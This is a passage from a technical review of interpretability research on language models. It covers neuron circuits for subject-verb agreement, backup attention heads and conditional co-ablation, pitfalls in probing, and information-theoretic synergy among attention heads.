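Arora and colleagues applied these tests to subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model read the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and the output measure was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. The four types of sentence differed in what came between the subject and the verb. For each type, the researchers scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the neurons with the highest scores and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs.

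With RelP scores, which take one backward pass to compute, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. A five-token prompt has about 2.3 million units to choose from, because a neuron counts as a separate unit at each token position. The researchers report the same findings when they calculate the scores without paired sentences.

This is good evidence that a ranking of individual neurons can find a group that works. It also suggests that the 200 neurons and the rest have little net interaction on this task, since the two fractions nearly sum to 1. It does not show how the 200 affect one another, whether each is necessary, or whether a different 200 would do as well.

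The number also depends on how the test treats the other neurons. A neuron with the same activation on every sentence keeps that activation under mean ablation, so the circuit doesn't need to include it even if the model relies on it. The test leaves attention heads intact, and subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ removes whatever the model can do when its neurons' activations don't vary. The 200 neurons therefore reproduce nearly all of the contribution that comes from neuron activations varying between sentences.

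The circuits were larger when the researchers ranked neurons by integrated gradients, which here estimates the effect of changing one neuron alone, than when they used RelP. They attribute this to noise and numerical error in integrated gradients. Another possible reason is that RelP scores don't measure only the effects of single neurons. When either of two neurons suffices, as in $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$ with both at 1, changing one neuron from 1 to 0 has no effect, so integrated gradients gives both a score of zero. RelP treats the function as its input times a fixed factor of one half and gives each neuron a score of one half, so both would enter the circuit. RelP may therefore find better groups because its score includes part of the neurons' joint effect, although nobody has tested this explanation for Llama.

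Much smaller groups can be enough if the test is less demanding. Oskin ranked the feed-forward neurons and attention channels in his GPT-2-sized model by their signed contributions to the predicted token's logit. Fifty-three components accounted for 90% of the net contribution to a prediction. Removing thirteen changed the model's answer, whereas removing thirteen random ones did not. The model still gave the same answer when he kept only eight at the final position and zeroed every other neuron and channel there. Keeping eight random components instead did not preserve the answer on any of the 115 predictions he tested.

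Oskin's circuits only have to keep one token in first place, and the model still processes earlier positions normally. Arora and colleagues' circuits have to reproduce the size of a logit difference over many sentences and at all positions. This difference may explain most of the gap between eight components and 200. If the eight and the thirteen come from the top of the same ranking, removing the eight alone would usually leave the answer unchanged, even though they are enough to produce it. This could happen without any interaction, as with the earlier flipping subsets.

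### An 18-neuron circuit in Pythia

Yao and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, which has 131,072 neurons. In most of their prompts, another noun separates the subject from the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors". They measured the agreement gap, which is the log-probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, or equivalently the difference between their logits. The gap averaged 3.48.

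They replaced the two fractions above with related ones. They measured necessity as the share of the gap that disappeared when they mean-ablated a group. To measure sufficiency, they took the group's activations from the same sentence with the subject's number changed, for example from "guard" to "guards", and patched them into the run on the original sentence. They then divided the resulting change in the gap by the change from running the model on the altered sentence. They preferred patching to ablating everything outside the group because it is hard to define what counts as outside.

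The researchers ranked neurons at the subject's position by RelP and looked for the smallest top-ranked group with at least 50% necessity and sufficiency. In the finished model, this group contained about 31 neurons. After 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when the model already handled agreement well, the same procedure gave a group of about 555. In ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M, the final groups ranged from 6 to 255 neurons, or from 6 to 58 excluding two runs with unstable training. Models with the same architecture, trained to do the same task, can therefore spread that task over very different numbers of neurons.

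Next, they built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons are at the subject's position in earlier layers and respond strongly to plural nouns. The head, in layer 13, carries the information to the position where the model predicts the verb. At that position, the other eight neurons, in the last two layers, raise or lower the logits of the verb forms. The table compares this circuit with the head alone and with all 114,688 neurons in the same layers and positions.

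| Changed components | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Head alone | 67% | 68% |
| Head and 18 neurons | 78% | 83% |
| Head and all neurons in those layers and positions | 83% | 88% |

The 18 neurons account for about 70% of what all the neurons add to the head's effect. This added effect is smaller than the neurons' own importance because the ten early neurons act largely through the head, so ablating them changes little once the head is ablated.

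Yao and colleagues used more than individual scores to find this circuit. They started with 21 candidates, some from RelP and others picked by hand because their outputs pointed in a direction that encodes number. They then removed the neuron whose deletion affected the circuit least, measured the remaining neurons again, and repeated this until they had removed three. If either of two neurons suffices, deleting just one has no effect, so deleting every apparently unnecessary neuron in one pass would remove both. Measuring again after the first deletion shows that the second neuron is now necessary. The procedure still cannot recover a neuron that was never a candidate.

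The circuit's sufficiency also depends on the kind of sentence. It stayed at 82% to 85% with new subjects, new verbs and sentences from Wikipedia, but fell to 42% when an adverb such as "often" came just before the verb. The researchers suspect that the eight late neurons respond specifically after a noun phrase.

Five of the late neurons work against the correct verb form, and ablating them provides one small test of additivity. Mean-ablating them one at a time raised the agreement gap by between 2.7% and 7.0%, and ablating all five together raised it by 24.7%. The five separate increases must sum to between 17.8% and 30.7%, so the result is compatible with additivity, but also with an interaction of up to about seven percentage points in either direction. Four of the five are in the last layer, where neurons cannot change one another's activations, so they had less opportunity to interact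 than neurons in most groups.

### How to credit neurons in a chain

A neuron's score can include or exclude its effects through later neurons. As in the earlier toy chain, letting the gradient flow back through later feed-forward layers credits two neurons with one effect, while blocking it understates the earlier neuron's importance. Yao and colleagues blocked it but wrote that there was "no clear unbiased choice". They checked how much this and other decisions changed the ranking.

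| Scoring methods compared | Neurons shared in the top 50 | Neurons shared in the top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on one sentence, or difference between paired sentences | 50, in the same order | 944 |
| Gradient blocked at later feed-forward layers, or not blocked | 42 | 356 |
| RelP, or integrated gradients | 44 | not reported |

All 18 neurons in the final circuit were among the top 35 in each of the blocked, unblocked and integrated-gradient rankings, so the choice of score makes little difference for a small group on this task. In a group of a thousand, however, blocking the path replaces about two thirds of the members.

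Yet the two groups of 1,024 had similar joint effects, with a necessity of 98% when the gradient was blocked and 95% when it was not. Attention heads account for much of both figures. In either ranking, the top 16 neurons supplied more than half of the necessity that the whole group added to the heads. The similarity is therefore weak evidence about the several hundred neurons that differ between the groups, which could be interchangeable or simply unimportant.

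Methods that start from the same activations and gradients can also miss the same neurons. If the methods agree, a random scoring error is less likely, but all of them would miss a neuron that has no effect until another one fails.

### Learned features that matter in combination

Learned features provide evidence that weak components can matter together. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, worked with cross-layer transcoders, separately trained networks that stand in for a model's feed-forward layers. Each transcoder feature becomes active on certain inputs and can write to several later layers. The researchers wanted to keep only a few features per prompt, because writing and checking a description of each one takes a lot of work.

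The basic method keeps the features with the highest gradient-based scores. A second version reconsiders some of the features near the cut-off. It pairs each one with eight of the top features and measures how much more of the original behaviour the two restore together than the sum of what they restore separately. If this excess is typically positive, the feature's score rises. This favours features that combine like factors in a product. A redundant feature gets no increase, because the pair restores less than that sum.

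They tested the selected features on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". The table gives the KL divergence between the original Llama-3.2-1B's predictions and the reduced model's. The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical.

| How the features were chosen | 50 features | 100 features | 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|
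| Patching features individually | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Gradient scores | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| Gradient scores with the bonus for pairs | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 |

The bonus helped at 50 features and made almost no difference at 200. Chen and colleagues calculate that 50 features chosen with the bonus work about as well as 75 chosen without it. The gain of 0.11 is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.6, although that spread would matter less if the two methods were compared prompt by prompt. Even with the bonus, 50 features had a faithfulness of only 0.30.

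In the first row, choosing features by actually patching each one gave a reasonable group of 50, but adding another 150 hardly improved it. Chen and colleagues found that these networks are very robust to changes in single features. If most single changes have almost no effect, measuring those effects gives little basis for choosing which features to add.

Learned features are one alternative to neurons as the unit of analysis. Some researchers instead look for components of the weight matrices that each carry out part of the computation, and others train models to have sparse circuits. A better unit might make each part easier to describe and could remove interactions that arise only because several neurons share one concept. But learned features can also be jointly necessary or redundant. Arora and colleagues add that these features reproduce the model imperfectly, leaving an error term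 that nobody can interpret, and that one concept may split into several features.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

Since 2023, researchers have documented cases of self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for an ablated component. Gong and colleagues (2026) return to one of the earliest examples, the circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Three "name-mover" heads normally copy "Mary" to the output. Earlier researchers had found eight other heads that take over when these three fail. The output measure is the correct name's logit minus the other name's, a difference of 2.57 in the intact model.

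| Heads ablated | Sum of single drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 heads | 0.67 | 1.30 |

These are the eleven heads compared earlier with a nearly additive random set. The primary heads were nearly additive among themselves, and the backups fell only slightly short of additivity. The main interaction is between the two groups, so testing either group separately would not reveal it. Ablating both groups together lowers the margin by 0.72 more than the sum of the drops from ablating each group alone.

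The primary heads' single effects also understate what they do in the intact model. Their outputs directly add 2.52 to the margin, more than eight times the 0.30 obtained by ablating them separately. When Gong and colleagues ablated all three, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39. So about half of the compensation came from heads not listed as backups.

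### Conditional co-ablation

To find backups, Gong and colleagues look for components whose effects grow after other components have gone. Their method, conditional co-ablation, requires someone to name the primary components first. It then works as follows:

1. Ablate one candidate in the intact model and record how the logits change.
2. Ablate all the primary components together and record the logits as a new reference.
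3. Ablate the same candidate as well and record how the logits change from that reference.
4. Calculate the size of each change, subtract the size in step 1 from the size in step 3, and rank the candidates by the difference.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities the same, and this measure counts it as no change. The method can be used without knowing the right answer. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 Small, it takes one run of the prompt set on the intact model and 283 further runs.

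The subtraction removes the importance that a candidate already had. The remainder reflects the sum of all the candidate's interactions with the primary components, as in the earlier Möbius expansion, although individual terms may cancel.

A short proof shows why scores from the intact model can miss a backup. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary components are present and 0 when they are not. Let $b$ be the activation of a backup, and let the output be

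$$y = q + (1 - q)\,b.$$

A third component has activation $n$, which does not appear in the formula. Suppose $b$ and $n$ are both 1. In the intact model $q = 1$, so the output is 1 whatever $b$ is. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and its gradient, $1 - q$, is zero. Ablating the third component also changes nothing, and its gradient is also zero. Since the two components have the same activation as well, any score that depends only on a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone must give them the same value.

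Removing the primary components makes the output $y = b$. Ablating the backup then lowers the output by 1, while ablating the irrelevant component still has no effect.

When all values are 0 or 1, this formula is the earlier either-suffices model. The backup is always active but affects the output only when the primary component fails. Other backups have an activation of zero until that failure. In the earlier example of preemption, where the output is $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_2$ stays at 0 as long as $x_1$ is 1, the gradient for $x_2$ is 1. The plain gradient would distinguish that backup from an irrelevant component, but the common score of gradient times activation would again be zero.

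### How well the method finds backups

Gong and colleagues tested how well several scores separate the eight known backups from the other 133 candidate heads. The table gives the probability that a random backup scores higher than a random head from the other 133, where 0.5 is chance.

| Score | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Gradient times activation in the intact model | 0.650 |
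| Ablation after removing the primary heads | 0.758 |
| Gradient times activation, change after removal | 0.911 |
| Ablation, change after removal (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

The comparison between the two states matters more than the choice between ablation and gradients. The result also depends on which heads are removed first. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that did similar damage at similar depth. Removing these gave a probability of only about 0.40.

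Although the probability was high across all 141 candidates, only four of the eight known backups were among the top eight heads. The other four may be unlisted backups or errors, so the researchers tested what the selected heads do. After removing the primary heads, they froze the top eight at their original outputs so that these heads could not compensate. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the eight known backups and 0.27 when they froze random heads.

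The original backup labels came from an experiment that removed the primary heads, which could favour a method based on the same operation. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five backups from attention patterns and output weights in the intact model. Their method scored 0.983 on this list, and ordinary ablation scored 0.444. How they built this list also shows a limit of the proof, which covers only information about one component at a time. Without any ablation, correlating each head's output size with those of the primary heads separated the original eight backups with a probability of 0.93.

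Normalisation does not explain the result. When the researchers held the normalisation scales at their intact values, the backups kept about 80% of their growth and the probability rose to 0.983, because other heads' effects grew less.

The evidence is weaker for other tasks. Across twelve tests with four kinds of primary heads, the method's scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head did, although the correlation was positive in eleven tests. In eight other models, removing the selected heads along with the primary ones did more damage than removing random heads. But it did more damage than the simpler choice of removing the next heads with the same attention pattern in only five of the eight.

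### Backups among neurons

Researchers have rarely tested backup between individual feed-forward neurons. Gong and colleagues ran their code on slices of neurons in GPT-2 Small, but only to check that it worked, and they report no results. In 2023, Yuheng Chen and colleagues described "degenerate knowledge neurons", which are different neurons that store the same fact. They would be redundant if one copy is enough. The disjoint subsets that Yavuz found in small models also suggest partial duplication, but they include only neurons with high individual scores.

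Studies of self-repair have also found that neurons help compensate for other components. Rushing and Nanda (2024) attribute part of self-repair to anti-erasure, in which small sets of neurons normally cancel some of a component's output and cancel less of it after an ablation. This shows that neurons depend on attention heads, but it does not show that one neuron can replace another.

Completeness tests, which ablate a circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains, give some indirect evidence about backups. When Arora and colleagues ablated their 200 neurons and left the rest intact, almost none of the neurons' contribution to agreement survived. Yao and colleagues ablated their small circuit and removed 78% of the agreement gap, five percentage points less than when they ablated all the neurons in the same layers and positions. The neurons outside the circuit therefore did little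 to compensate in either study. By contrast, ablating the three primary heads in GPT-2 Small left 89% of the margin.

That does not rule out backups for particular neurons. Some backups may already be in the circuit, and ablating a whole circuit can also remove the information that a backup needs. Both agreement circuits include neurons that process the subject's number early on, so ablating these neurons may leave a later neuron with no signal from which to restore the right verb. The GPT-2 experiment, by contrast, removed only heads near the end of the process and left the backups' inputs largely intact.

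A closer test for neurons would ablate only a few late ones, such as those in Pythia-1B that favour the correct verb form, and look for others whose effects grow. Testing every neuron at one token position this way with conditional co-ablation would take about 262,000 runs of the prompt set. Comparing gradients before and after the ablation would take only two backward passes per prompt, and this worked almost as well for attention heads. For neurons, it could produce a short list of candidates, which an experimenter would then have to ablate together with the original neurons.

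## Dependence found by probes and by joint information

Ablation and patching change a neuron and measure the effect on the output. Researchers can also leave the model unchanged, record its neurons on many inputs and test what they can predict from the recordings. If several neurons together predict something that none of them predicts alone, this is a finding about the information they carry. It does not establish that the neurons interact, because it can hold even when their effects on the output are exactly additive.

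### Probes and their pitfalls

A probe is a classifier, separate from the model, that researchers train on recorded neuron values to predict a label, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe does well on new examples, the neurons carry information about the label. Researchers can train probes on different groups of neurons to find out whether a few neurons hold most of this information or whether it is spread over many. Like correlated activations, probe results do not show that the neurons interact.

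In 2020, Durrani and colleagues described BERT's neurons as "more distributed and coupled" than those of XLNet, a model of the same size with a different training objective. They meant that in BERT the same neurons often helped to identify several grammatical properties, while in XLNet each property had more neurons of its own. Neurons that are coupled in this sense need not affect one another.

The same study shows how widely a model can duplicate information. The researchers trained a probe on all of BERT's coordinates and then zeroed all but a fifth of the probe's inputs. For parts of speech, accuracy was 90% with the top-ranked fifth and 28% with a random fifth. For a harder task, labelling each word's role in the syntax of the sentence, the figures were 75% and 71%, so almost any large sample of neurons held most of the information the probe could use for that task. BERT itself ran normally,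 so the result does not show that it could do without the other neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, criticised the usual way of testing neuron rankings. Researchers trained a probe, ranked neurons with it, and then measured how well the same probe worked with only the top-ranked neurons. A high score could mean that the ranking was good, or that the probe was good enough to succeed with a poor ranking.

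To separate the two, they tested the 768 coordinates of multilingual BERT's word representations on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. They paired each of two probes with seven rankings of the coordinates: three produced by different methods, the same three reversed, and a random one. One probe was linear, and the other assumed each neuron's values follow a bell curve. In almost half of the cases, as expected, all three original rankings did better than the random one and all three reversed rankings did worse. In the others, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking.

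Part of the bell-curve probe's success came from memorising words. To measure this, Antverg and Belinkov also trained the probes to predict labels randomly assigned to words, which can only be learned by memorisation, and the bell-curve probe did relatively well. The bell-curve probe's ranking of neurons was still useful, because the linear probe did better with small sets of neurons from that ranking than with those from its own.

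Their second criticism is that a model may not use the information that a probe finds. For example, a neuron may carry information about a noun's number but write it in a direction that later layers ignore. They introduced a ranking that needs no probe and sorts neurons by how much their average value differs between labels. This ranking did not do best in the probing tests. But when the researchers changed the top neurons of each ranking inside the model, they found that the model used this ranking's neurons more than those selected by the two probes.

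### Voting probes and a random forest

Besides shifting activations, Zhao and colleagues used their empirical gradients as input to probes. They built a collection of 22 multiple-choice tasks, most with 8,000 questions, and gave them to Llama2-7B. For each question, they used NeurGrad to estimate how strongly each neuron raised or lowered the probability of each answer option. This gave each neuron one gradient per option, and the probes had to predict the correct option from these gradients.

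Two of the probes take a vote. The polarity probe uses only the signs of the slopes. It selects neurons whose slope for the right answer had the same sign on most training questions. On a new question, each selected neuron votes for every option for which its slope has this usual sign, and the option with the most votes wins. If $S$ is the set of selected neurons, $s_i(a)$ the sign for neuron $i$ and option $a$, and $\bar{s}_i$ the neuron's usual sign, then

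$$\text{votes}(a) = \sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[s_i(a) = \bar{s}_i\big],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 when the signs match and 0 otherwise. The magnitude probe works the same way but selects neurons whose slope is consistently the highest, or consistently the lowest, for the right answer. Both treat neurons as independent, since no neuron's vote depends on the value of another.

The third probe is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each neuron's value is the index of the option for which the neuron has its largest slope. A decision tree divides the training questions into groups by one neuron's value, then divides each group by another neuron's value, and so on until it reaches a prediction. The effect of one neuron's value on the prediction can therefore depend on the values of other neurons. The main experiment used 100 trees with no limit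 on depth.

The table shows some of the results, and the numbers in brackets are how many neurons each probe used. Few-shot prompts begin with solved examples, unlike zero-shot prompts.

| Task | Prompt | Model's own answers | Better voting probe | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is one sentence a paraphrase of another? (PAWS) | Zero-shot | 0.500 | 0.792 (128) | 1.000 (58,200) |
| How many stars did the reviewer give? (Amazon) | Few-shot | 0.484 | 0.568 (128) | 1.000 (84,055) |
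| In which year was this true? (TempLAMA) | Few-shot | 0.260 | 0.411 (4) | 1.000 (106,140) |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | Few-shot | 0.510 | 0.586 (64) | 0.683 (67,771) |
| Commonsense questions (CSQA) | Few-shot | 0.610 | 0.634 (8,192) | 0.618 (94,246) |
| What is likely to happen next? (SWAG) | Few-shot | 0.410 | 0.471 (64) | 0.416 (95,311) |

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the forest's higher average accuracy that the interplay among neurons is crucial for representing language skills. The comparison does not establish this, because the forest and the voting probes differ in several other ways.

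The forest used between about 12,000 and 114,000 neurons, depending on the task, while the voting probes could use at most 8,192. The forest also learned from the training questions how much weight to give each neuron, while the voting probes gave every selected neuron an equal vote. Either difference could raise the forest's accuracy even if no combination of neurons carried extra information. This is the first problem that Antverg and Belinkov identified, that higher accuracy can come from a better probe rather than from the neurons.

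The three probes also have different inputs, but this matters little when there are only two options. On PAWS, where the answers are "yes" and "no", 97% of neurons had slopes of opposite sign for the two words, and the slopes had a correlation of −0.9996. If one slope is the negative of the other, the larger one is positive, so knowing which is larger is the same as knowing their signs. All three probes then receive essentially the same information from each neuron, which is not true with four or five options.

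### The perfect scores

The forest scored 1.000 on eight of the 22 tasks with few-shot prompts, and on eight with zero-shot prompts. For most tasks, that means no errors on 1,000 test questions. This is hard to believe for the Amazon task, because two customers can write almost the same review while one gives four stars and the other five, so even a perfect reader would make mistakes. On TempLAMA, Llama2-7B's own answers were hardly better than guessing.

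Zhao and colleagues do not explain the scores. Some test questions may also have appeared in the training data. A forest of unlimited depth can memorise its training questions almost completely, so it would answer those questions correctly without having learned anything general. The scores could also result from an error in the evaluation.

The eight tasks with perfect scores account for most of the forest's advantage. With few-shot prompts, the forest led the better voting probe by an average of 40 percentage points on these tasks. On the other 14, its average lead was under 6 points and its median lead was under 3. It did slightly worse than the better voting probe on four of those 14: CSQA, SWAG, film reviews and one test of factual recall.

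Without the perfect scores, the evidence for useful combinations of neurons is the forest's lead of around 10 points on several tasks, such as MNLI and classifying news articles, and 30 points on language identification (0.991 against 0.695). These differences may come partly from combinations of neurons, but the larger number of neurons and the learned weights could also explain them.

### Tree depth and interaction

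A tree of depth one makes a single split, so its prediction depends on a single neuron. If tree $t$ splits on neuron $i(t)$, the forest's total score for an option is

$$F(x) = \sum_t h_t\big(x_{i(t)}\big) = \sum_i s_i(x_i),$$

where $h_t$ is the score from tree $t$, and $s_i$ collects the scores of all trees that split on neuron $i$. This score is additive.

A decision tree of depth two can split on neuron 1 and then on neuron 2, so the effect of neuron 2 on the prediction can depend on neuron 1. Suppose two neurons are each on for half of the questions, independently of each other, and the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of them is on (exclusive-or). Either neuron alone predicts the answer no better than chance. The best additive score gets three of the four combinations right, while a tree of depth two gets all four. In general, a tree of depth $d$ can represent interactions among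 at most $d$ neurons, because each prediction depends on at most $d$ splits.

A tree's maximum depth is only an upper limit on the order of the interactions. Suppose the answer is "yes" when at least two of three neurons are on. An additive count of the active neurons is enough to find the answer, but a single tree needs three levels to do the same. A deep tree may therefore do better than a shallow one only because it can use more neurons.

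Trees can also miss an interaction that exists, because the usual training method chooses each split for its immediate benefit. In the exclusive-or example, splitting on either neuron first brings no benefit, so the method is unlikely to find the pair among thousands of other neurons. The cases where the forest failed to beat the voting probes are therefore not strong evidence against interactions either.

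Zhao and colleagues varied the maximum tree depth with the number of neuron features fixed at 1,024, but they halved the number of trees each time they doubled the depth. The table shows the setting that worked best for each task and how many of these tasks had a perfect few-shot score in the main experiment.

| Best depth limit | Number of trees | Tasks | Perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | Commonsense questions | 0 of 1 |
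| 16 | 64 | MNLI, SWAG, stereotypes | 0 of 3 |
| 32 | 32 | News topics, factual recall (in English and in five languages), inference in five languages | 0 of 4 |
| 64 | 16 | Parts of speech, fact-checking, toxicity, language identification | 0 of 4 |
| 128 | 8 | Grammatical errors, film reviews, reviews in five languages | 1 of 3 |
| 256 | 4 | Phrase types, names, Amazon, PAWS, hallucination, parts of speech in five languages | 6 of 6 |
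| 1,024 | 1 | TempLAMA | 1 of 1 |

The researchers conclude that factual tasks favour flatter structures and linguistic tasks favour deeper ones. TempLAMA is an exception, because it tests factual knowledge but worked best with the deepest setting. Fact-checking also had the same best depth as part-of-speech tagging, which is a linguistic task.

The last column suggests that memorisation could also explain much of the pattern. With few-shot prompts, every task whose best depth was 256 or more had a perfect score. If the forest succeeded on these tasks by memorising, it would need deep trees. The match between deep trees and perfect scores is looser with zero-shot prompts, where one test of factual recall also had a perfect score although its best depth was 32.

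The largest depth limits may not have affected the trees. Thirteen levels are enough to separate 6,000 training questions if each split divides its group evenly. Real trees split less evenly and grow deeper, but they would rarely need hundreds of levels. The main change between the settings of 256 and 1,024 was probably the reduction from four trees to one. The experiment also started at a depth of two, so it never tested an additive forest.

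A better test would train two probes on the same neurons, features and questions. The first would be additive with learned weights, such as logistic regression or a series of depth-one trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The second would be a series of depth-two trees trained the same way. If the second did better on questions that neither had been trained on, pairs of neurons would carry information about the answer that an additive probe cannot use. Trees of depth three would test for combinations of three neurons.

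To rule out other differences between the probes as the cause of the deeper trees' advantage, a researcher could shuffle each neuron's values separately among questions with the same right answer. This preserves what each neuron alone predicts but removes any connection between neurons beyond the answer itself, so an ideal additive probe would do as well as any other. If the deeper trees still predicted better on the shuffled data, their advantage would have to come from something other than combinations of neurons.

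### Many groups of neurons carry the same information

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether different neurons could support the same prediction. They ranked all the neurons of Llama2-7B by how reliably each one indicated the right answer, divided the ranking into 5,504 consecutive groups of 64, and trained a magnitude probe on each group. They call the neurons substitutable because accuracy fell only gradually from the top groups to the bottom, and even the lowest-ranked groups did better than guessing.

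Much of this follows from the architecture, because neuron $i$ acts only through its output vector $w_i$. If $s$ is the gradient of the output measure with respect to the stream just after the layer, the neuron's gradient is

$$g_i = w_i \cdot s.$$

All 11,008 neurons in one layer of Llama2-7B share the same $s$ at a given token position. Because $s$ has only 4,096 coordinates, the gradients of 4,096 suitable neurons determine those of the other 6,912. Any group of 64 neurons in the layer gives 64 measurements of this same vector. NeurGrad's sign factor makes the relation less exact, but we still expect many groups to carry similar information, even if no neuron affects another.

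Here, "substitutable" means only that a probe can use either group; the model might not be able to. An experimenter would have to ablate one group to find out whether the other takes over as a backup.

The selected neurons also seem to depend on the wording of the answers. On PAWS, a probe built with one prompt kept almost all of its advantage over guessing when the researchers changed the instructions or the solved examples, but lost much of it when they changed the possible answers from "yes" and "no" to "a" and "b". The slopes measure effects on particular answer words, so some of the neurons may be connected to saying "yes" more than to recognising a paraphrase.

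The success of these probes does not settle whether neurons contribute additively, because NeurGrad's sign factor can make its estimates change between questions when only an activation's sign changes. Repeating the experiment with plain gradients would be more informative. If the model's output were a fixed linear function of its neurons, a neuron's gradient for the word "yes" would be the same on every question, and no probe could use it to tell questions apart.

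### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Information theory offers a way to describe joint prediction without choosing a classifier. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain how to divide the information that two variables $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry about a target $Y$ into four parts:

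$$\begin{aligned} I(X_1, X_2; Y) &= R + U_1 + U_2 + S, \\ I(X_1; Y) &= R + U_1, \\ I(X_2; Y) &= R + U_2. \end{aligned}$$

Redundant information $R$ is available from either variable. Unique information, $U_1$ or $U_2$, is available from only one of them. Synergy $S$ is available only from both together. In exclusive-or, the standard example of synergy, each neuron alone gives no information about whether exactly one is on, but the two together give one bit.

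The three equations have four unknowns, so solving them requires another rule. A common one sets $R$ to the smaller of $I(X_1; Y)$ and $I(X_2; Y)$. The table applies this rule to two neurons that are each on half the time and are independent except in the last row. All information is in bits. The final column gives the causal interaction for comparison, calculated with the earlier signed formula.

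| Output | Neuron 1 alone | Neuron 2 alone | Both | Redundant | Unique | Synergy | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if exactly one is on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 | +1 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| $x_1x_2$, neurons always equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

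Synergy and interaction measure different things. The effects of the two neurons on the sum $x_1 + x_2$ are exactly additive, yet the sum has twice as much synergy as the product, because predicting a total requires knowing both parts. Another rule for $R$ would change the amount, but $R$ must lie between 0 and 0.5 here, so the sum's synergy is always at least 0.5 bits. In the last row, the neurons interact but have no synergy, because they are always on or off together, so either one predicts the output perfectly.

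The amount of synergy also depends on how it is defined. For the product of two independent neurons, Riedl and Rosas calculate 0.31 bits using a different definition, the most information that someone could reveal about the output without revealing anything about either neuron separately. For example, saying that the two neurons have different values reveals neither value but rules out an output of 1. Riedl and Rosas point out that some requirements behind the competing definitions are incompatible, so researchers have to choose a definition that suits the problem.

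### A synergistic core of attention heads

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied this kind of decomposition to attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and to experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. Experts are alternative feed-forward blocks, only some of which are active for each token. They left ordinary feed-forward layers to future work, so the study has no results for single neurons.

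The researchers gave the models prompts on topics from grammar to abstract reasoning and recorded each head's output while the model generated 100 tokens. They kept only the length of the output at each token, discarding its direction. For every pair of heads, they measured how much information the two lengths at one token gave about the two lengths at the next. They counted the part available only from the pair together at both tokens as synergy, and the part available from either head alone at both tokens as redundancy. They then averaged these values over each head's pairs and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant.

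Heads in the middle layers ranked as mainly synergistic, and those in early and late layers as mainly redundant. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it. The target in these measurements was the heads' own later activity, so a pair of heads can be highly synergistic without jointly affecting the model's answer.

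The ablations address this gap only in part. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of heads also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads, while noise in the most redundant heads lowered it the least.

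These results suggest that the ranking picks out important heads, but they do not show that synergy makes them important. The most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads came from the whole model. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would show whether synergy matters beyond a head's position. The experiments also do not measure causal interaction between heads, since a group of heads with large but additive effects would produce the same result.

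The researchers also trained half of the heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. Training the more synergistic half improved accuracy more than training a random or redundant half when they used reinforcement learning, but the choice of half made no significant difference when they used supervised training on worked solutions. They suggest that synergy supports generalisation but not memorisation, though here too the two halves come mostly from different layers.

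Riedl and Rosas describe the synergistic heads as causally necessary for tasks that require integrating information. Rosas is an author of both papers, so this is not an independent assessment. In their practical guidelines, however, they warn that synergy in recorded data does not by itself justify a causal conclusion. To support a claim about mechanism, they recommend ablating components or comparing how well models with increasing orders of interaction fit the data. The second method resembles the comparison between trees of depth one and depth two.

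### The limit to pairs

Almost all such studies of large models work with pairs, because the number of terms in the full decomposition grows too fast. It has 4 terms for two variables, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and nearly 8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas call the full calculation intractable for six or more variables.

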